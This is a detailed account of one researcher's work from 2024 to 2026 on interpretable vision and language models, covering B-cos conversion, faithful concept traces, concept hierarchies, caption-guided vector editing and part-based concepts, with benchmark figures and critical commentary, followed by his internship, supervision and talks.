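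De Santis and colleagues raised a problem with comparing bottlenecks by accuracy. When a bottleneck has about as many concepts as the original vector has numbers, a classifier that can use all of them can recover the vector from the scores, and earlier studies got similar accuracy with random words as concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore limited how many concepts could matter before comparing methods. When about five concepts had to account for 95% of a class score, DN-CBM reached 46.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 60.2% with a larger version. Their own method, M-CBM, reached 72.2%.

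M-CBM had an advantage in this test because it takes its concepts from a network already trained on ImageNet, while DN-CBM's come from CLIP and a general image collection. M-CBM also costs more, at about 16 US cents per concept for GPT-4.1 to name the concept and label examples, or some $420 for ImageNet. But DN-CBM's accuracy was about 26 points below the 72.9% reported in its own paper, while M-CBM's was only 4 points below that of the network it was built from. Rao and colleagues had reported that explanations could be made much shorter with little loss of accuracy, but that does not hold with a limit as strict as five concepts.

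Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *AnyBottle*. They agree that bottlenecks with thousands of concepts are hard to inspect and that a single comparison with CLIP's text vectors can miss a concept's boundaries. Their method still starts from an SAE, but it adds concepts one at a time, choosing whichever best explains the remaining disagreement with an ordinary classifier trained on the same features. It needed an average of 145 concepts across six image datasets. With so few, a program can test each proposed name by generating or editing pictures, and a person can check the result. DN-CBM, one of the baselines, was more accurate only on skin lesions, where it used about ten times as many concepts. Stammer and colleagues do not establish how often the new names are right.

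All these bottlenecks explain only the step from concepts to label. Someone looking at the ball pit example can't tell which pixels activated "spheres", because CLIP is an ordinary network. FaCT, which Rao and others published in 2025, deals with the earlier step, from pixels to concepts. In 2024 he was working on a more general way of making trained networks interpretable.

### Converting a trained network

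B-cos networks split each output exactly into pixel contributions, but researchers had to train them from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for a model like CLIP. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted networks that others had already trained. Shreyash Arya wrote a master's thesis on the subject, which Rao helped supervise. Arya, Rao and Böhle shared first authorship of the paper, and Böhle was at Kyutai by the time it appeared at the NeurIPS conference.

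Several of the differences between ordinary and B-cos networks turned out to be superficial. B-cos networks take six colour channels, the usual red, green and blue plus the inverse of each, so that their explanations can be shown in colour. An ordinary network first normalises each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, an inverse channel is exactly the negative of the original. If $r$ is the normalised red value and $w$ its weight, then

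$$\tfrac{w}{2}\,r+\left(-\tfrac{w}{2}\right)(-r)=w\,r$$

so the network can take six channels and compute exactly what it did before. It can also keep its ReLU functions, which set negative values to zero. For any given image, a ReLU just multiplies each value by one or zero, and that fits into the matrix $W(x)$ that summarises a B-cos network. Nor do the weights have to be scaled to length 1, because a normalisation step after a layer cancels the scale anyway. An ordinary network is therefore already a B-cos network with $B=1$ and with bias terms.

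The remaining two changes, raising $B$ to 2 and removing the biases, do alter what the network computes, so it has to be trained further afterwards. On the grid pointing game, the small network ResNet-18 scored 87.4% after fine-tuning with $B=2$ but 33.8% with $B=1$, and keeping the biases reduced the score to about 47%. Arya and colleagues also tried making the changes gradually, but making them all at once worked about as well and was simpler.

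They converted twelve networks and trained each for another 90 passes through ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of six of them. The last column shows the accuracy of each original network after the same additional training without conversion.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Original, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
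| ResNet-50 (newer weights) | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| ViTc-L | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Ten of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than B-cos versions trained from scratch, and their heatmaps did about as well on the grid pointing game. DenseNet-121 matched the accuracy of its from-scratch version 4.7 times as fast in the paper's training curves (5.0 in its results table), and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, did so 9.0 times as fast. The average speedup was 5.2 times, excluding the two largest transformers with convolutional first layers, which never matched the accuracy of their from-scratch versions. The speedups also don't count the time spent training the original network, which is fair if a trained one is already available.

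The paper says that converted networks often outperform ordinary ones too. The last column suggests that this comes mostly from the extra training. When the ordinary networks received the same extra training, they beat the converted ones in ten of twelve cases, usually by less than a point but by 2.8 points for ViT-Ti. The training recipe also caused most of the large loss on the newer ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.7% even without conversion.

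### A converted CLIP

Arya and colleagues then converted CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, training it to produce the same vectors as the original. They tested it on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose name best matches the image, without having seen labelled examples. A version trained on ImageNet pictures scored 59% on ImageNet, against 60% for the original, and both scored 71% on CIFAR10. Accuracy fell much further on more specialised tasks, from 54% to 37% on car models, from 58% to 38% on handwritten digits and from 30% to 11% on house numbers. Training on CC3M instead gave 32% on traffic signs, against 21% for the ImageNet version and 35% for the original, but reduced the ImageNet score to 52%. Arya and colleagues call these results competitive, which is true for everyday photographs but not for car models, handwritten digits or house numbers.

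In return, the converted CLIP can show which pixels make an image match a phrase such as "A photo of a cow". The first maps were more accurate than Grad-CAM's but quite diffuse. The researchers made them much sharper by giving more weight to the image parts that best matched the phrase. But the sharper maps explain this reweighted match, not the score CLIP uses to classify.

### Copying a teacher's heatmaps

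The converted CLIP learned by imitating another network's output. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network imitates the class probabilities of a larger "teacher", but it can reach the same answers from different evidence. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle et al., 2024), on which Rao was one of three joint first authors, added a term to the training loss that grows as the cosine similarity between the two networks' heatmaps falls. With only 50 ImageNet pictures per class, this raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% and a B-cos student's from 35.3% to 43.9%. With the full dataset, the ordinary student stayed at 71.8% and the B-cos student gained 0.3 points, so the heatmaps help mainly when data are scarce. They also passed on some of what a teacher had learned from model guidance. On Waterbirds-100, with a teacher guided to rely on the bird, the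 added term raised a ConvNeXt student's accuracy on unfamiliar pairings of bird and background from 20.5% to 32.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

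## 2025 to 2026: tracing concepts through the network and work on larger models

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set out to explain how a network detects concepts, a step that concept bottlenecks leave opaque. Most existing methods for locating a concept in an image were post-hoc, so their heatmaps could be wrong. Researchers who extract concepts from a trained classifier can only estimate how much each one mattered, because the classifier itself never uses the extracted concepts.

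FaCT ("faithful concept traces") is a classifier that lets people calculate both steps exactly, from pixels to concepts and from concepts to the class score. Amin Parchami-Araghi led the project, and Schiele and Jonas Fischer, also of the institute, jointly advised it. The paper appeared at NeurIPS.

### From pixels to concepts to the score

The researchers started with B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet and left their weights unchanged. At a chosen layer they inserted a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the vector at each position in the layer's grid from a few concepts, usually 16 or 32 out of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only these rebuilt vectors, so information can reach the output only through the concepts.

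For any given image, the B-cos layers after the SAE act together as one plain matrix. If $U_{ijk}$ is the strength of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the score for class $c$ is

$$L_c=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i,j}\widetilde{W}_c(U)_{ijk}\,U_{ijk}\Big)$$

and the part in brackets is the contribution of concept $k$. The layers before the SAE also act as a matrix, which links the concept to the image:

$$\sum_{i,j}U_{ijk}=\sum_p\widetilde{W}_k(I)_p\,I_p$$

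The left side is the concept's total strength, and each term on the right is the contribution of one input value $I_p$. The sum is exact only because the SAE, like the B-cos layers, has no bias terms.

The paper's main example is a picture of a school bus. An early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the class score. The same calculation works between layers, where an early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the strength of a later concept for wheels.

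All classes draw on the same concepts, which helps to explain mistakes. When FaCT classified one basketball picture as volleyball, the concept contributions showed that balls, jerseys and limbs had raised the scores for both classes. The heatmaps for the two classes didn't show the reason for the mistake.

The sums are exact for FaCT but not for the B-cos network it came from, because the rebuilt vectors differ slightly from the originals. Using the rebuilt vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% at every layer and for every type of network in the main comparison. It also added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

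Parchami-Araghi and his co-authors tested whether the concepts with the largest contributions also matter most when removed. On 400 images from 50 classes, they deleted concepts one after another, starting with the most important. The score fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than when they used two existing estimates of importance. At early layers, accuracy fell sharply after they deleted just a few concepts. These concepts were active on every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent an average of the network's features. If so, part of the score comes from concepts that do little to explain a particular picture. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers kept these concepts and deleted only the others.

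### The C²-score

A concept is easier to understand if it responds to the same thing in every picture. Researchers had checked for this by comparing concepts with object parts that people outlined by hand, but a network's concepts need not match those parts. One FaCT concept responded to ships' masts, which the annotators had not outlined. The C²-score instead uses DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images and tends to produce similar vectors for corresponding parts of different objects.

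For each image $I$ that activates concept $k$, the method averages DINOv2's vectors across the picture, weighting each place by its value in the concept's heatmap. The resulting vector $E^k(I)$ describes what the concept responded to. The method then compares these vectors for every pair of images:

$$\text{Consistency}^k=\sum_{I\neq J}S^{k,I}\,S^{k,J}\cos\big(E^k(I),E^k(J)\big)$$

Here $S^{k,I}$ is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image $I$, so images that activate the concept more count more. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a "random" concept with random heatmaps. Without this subtraction, methods that look for concepts within a single class would have an unfair advantage, because images of one class resemble each other. The random concept's consistency was about 0.40 within a class and 0.0005 across all of ImageNet.

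At the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, while the B-cos network's own feature maps scored 0.09. At the third of four blocks in a DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11.

DINOv2 is itself an opaque network, so its measure of similarity needs to be checked against human judgment. In a study, 38 volunteers rated how easy it was to interpret 200 of FaCT's concepts and 60 ordinary feature maps, and they found FaCT's concepts much easier. Every volunteer's ratings of the late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 volunteers.

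To test whether the heatmaps helped, the study also showed each concept to some people with them and to others without. The heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on the five-point scale. But the paper's plot of this comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. About four people rated each version, so some of those averages were probably low by chance and would have risen in a second round even without heatmaps.

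Some of FaCT's concepts still got low ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say it is an open question whether a network with only interpretable concepts could be as accurate.

### CFM: concepts for each part of an image

In *CFM* (2026), presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Kai Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues addressed a different limitation of Discover-then-Name. The SAE in Discover-then-Name analyses a single vector for the whole image, so it can't show where a concept is or help with tasks such as segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. Wittenmayer had written his master's thesis on finding hierarchies of concepts, with Rao among his supervisors.

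The transformer version of CLIP divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each one. These vectors are noisy, so the researchers smooth them by averaging over patches with similar content. An SAE with 8,192 units then reconstructs each patch's vector using about 12 of them. It is trained with a nested method named after Matryoshka dolls. The first group of units has to reconstruct the vector as well as it can alone, the first two groups have to do so together, and so on. This pushes broad concepts into the first group and finer details into the later ones.

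CFM then looks for concepts that depend on each other. If "turtle" is active in nearly all the patches where "turtle shell" is active, CFM makes "turtle" the parent of "turtle shell". Checking patches avoids false links, such as one between cows and fields, which often appear in the same picture but in different places. CFM also uses the hierarchy to name concepts. A later unit may represent only the detail that its parent lacks, so CFM adds the parent's dictionary vector to the unit's own before looking for the closest word.

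The researchers tested CFM on segmentation with labels that a user supplies as words. Segmentation is usually scored from 0 to 100 by how much the predicted and correct regions overlap. CFM averaged 41.3 across eight benchmarks, compared with 41.4 for the smoothed version of CLIP that it analyses. On ImageNet it reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for Discover-then-Name and 80.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own vectors. Users can also edit the concepts. In one example, removing "cake" took the cake out of an automatically written caption but left the drink.

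As with Discover-then-Name, good accuracy doesn't show that the names are right. When annotators described about 1,000 concepts in their own words, CFM's names were closer to the descriptions than randomly drawn names were, but this is a weak test. Wittenmayer and colleagues say that naming needs improvement. In a transformer, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a concept map shows where CLIP represents a concept but not exactly which pixels activated it.

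### TEVI: editing an image's vector to match a caption

*TEVI* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to improve CLIP's matching of images and texts. Mahajan and Rao again shared first authorship. The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Rao's CV also lists a 2026 workshop paper by the same five authors on the same idea, which was probably an earlier version.

The problem is that an image usually contains more than its caption mentions. A photograph may show a person and a keyboard when the caption mentions only the person. One hypothesis is that this imbalance causes the separation between CLIP's image and text vectors. TEVI therefore removes from the image's vector whatever the caption leaves out:

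$$\varepsilon_{v|q}=W_D^{\top}(z\odot m_q)+b$$

Here $z$ contains the strengths of the SAE's units for image $v$. A small network turns the caption $q$ into the mask $m_q$, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. Multiplying $z$ by the mask weakens the units that are less relevant to the caption. The decoder $W_D$, with its bias $b$, then rebuilds the image's vector from the masked strengths. The small network is trained to bring each rebuilt vector closer to the image's own caption than to other captions.

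Before training any mask, the researchers checked that an SAE allows such edits. They used synthetic pictures of digits with known attributes and reversed the naming method of Discover-then-Name, setting each dictionary vector to the text vector of one attribute. When they switched off the three units for stroke thickness, a classifier could only guess the thickness but still recognised the other attributes.

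For real photographs with captions that named two objects, they edited the image's vector for one object at a time. The edited vector was closer to the chosen object 79.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a mask applied directly to CLIP's vector without an SAE and 50% for guessing.

TEVI also improved search, but the SAE contributed little to the improvement. On one benchmark of detailed captions, the original CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 20.4% of images, TEVI for 24.5%, and the mask without an SAE for 24.3%. Because TEVI has to edit each image separately for each caption, the researchers mostly used it to reorder CLIP's ten best matches. Mahajan and colleagues trained their CLIP models on about 12 million captioned images and say that extending the method to models trained on billions remains a challenge.

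### DisParQ: one concept in each place

Adam Pardyl of Jagiellonian University in Kraków and Siddhartha Gairola of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics led *DisParQ*, a preprint from October 2026 on which Rao is the third of seven authors. In an SAE, several concepts can be active in the same place, and a single unit's strength may reflect both what a part is and what it looks like. DisParQ separates what a part is from what it looks like. It also needs no captions or class labels to find concepts, because it analyses DINOv2 instead of CLIP.

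The method has a bank of 1,024 reference vectors, one per concept. For each image, it selects the 16 that fit best overall, then assigns every place in the image to the closest of the 16. For each resulting region, it takes the difference between the region's average vector and the concept's reference vector, and replaces that difference with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. For example, the concept might be "wheel" and the codebook entry might represent the type of wheel. A small transformer then reconstructs DINOv2's vector for the whole image from these codes and their positions.

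A linear classifier reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet with the reconstructed vectors, compared with 83.4% with DINOv2's own vectors. In a user study, 120 people saw examples of a concept and picked the matching region of a new image from four options. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for an older method called PIP-Net and 53% for CFM. The comparison with CFM is somewhat uneven because DisParQ trains a new model for each dataset and uses DINOv2, while CFM used a general set of concepts from CLIP.

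Pardyl and colleagues warn that concepts that look coherent may still encode misleading correlations and don't show whether a prediction is fair or reliable. DisParQ also lacks FaCT's exact sums, because DINOv2 and the transformer that reads the codes are both ordinary networks. The researchers instead estimate how much a concept mattered by removing it, running the transformer again and measuring how far the class score falls.

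### B-cos versions of language models and vision transformers

CFM, TEVI and DisParQ all start from ordinary networks, so none of them can trace a concept exactly to pixels as FaCT does. Two other papers make B-cos versions of more kinds of network. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converts BERT and two similar language models. Users normally fine-tune such models for a particular task, so the researchers combined the conversion with fine-tuning. The explanations show how much each word or part of a word contributed, instead of each pixel. The converted BERT was about 1% less accurate than the ordinary one at classifying news topics and hate speech, and 4.2% less accurate on film reviews. Its explanations beat six post-hoc methods on nearly every test of faithfulness. The exception was a text version of the grid pointing game with film reviews, where they scored 70.3 and the best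 post-hoc method, applied to the ordinary BERT, scored 71.3.

B-cosification had worked less well on vision transformers, the design behind most large vision models. In *Align Once to Explain* (ALOE), Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) therefore used unlabelled images to train the converted network to reproduce the original's internal vectors at three depths. They converted SigLIP2, a Google model similar to CLIP, with about three million images, compared with the roughly ten billion used to train the original. The converted model reached 83.7% on ImageNet, against 84.2% for the original. For a transformer trained on labelled images, the new method was 9.2 points more accurate than the earlier conversion. The converted models' heatmaps scored 16 to 30 points higher on the grid pointing game than post-hoc maps of the original SigLIP2 and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. ALOE's Hugging Face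 model page now recommends a newer version for DINOv3.

### Internship, supervision and talks

Rao spent June to December 2025 as an applied scientist intern at Amazon in Melbourne. According to his CV, he built a system that uses vision-language models to find and fix defects in product images, and Amazon used it in a live test on its Australian shopping site.

The CV lists four master's theses he supervised or co-supervised, by Parchami-Araghi, Arya, Wittenmayer and Raphael Maser. All four also wrote papers with him on related subjects as first or joint first author. Since March 2026 he has also supervised a student assistant working on a benchmark for reasoning in multimodal models, which handle several kinds of input, such as images and text. He was a teaching assistant for Saarland University's computer vision course in 2023 and 2024 and for its seminar on explainable machine learning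 in the winter of 2025–26.

Rao has helped organise six workshops on explainable computer vision since 2024, two a year, at the field's main conferences. He gave his first invited talk at a symposium on explainable AI in Mainz in November 2024. In 2025 he spoke online to a summer school in Hyderabad and to Guide Labs in San Francisco, and in May 2026 he spoke in Tübingen about making vision-language models interpretable.

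On his website, Rao says he aims to understand how deep networks work inside and to use that knowledge to build "trustworthy, performant, and safe systems". In late October 2026, his publication list at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics did not yet include a doctoral thesis.
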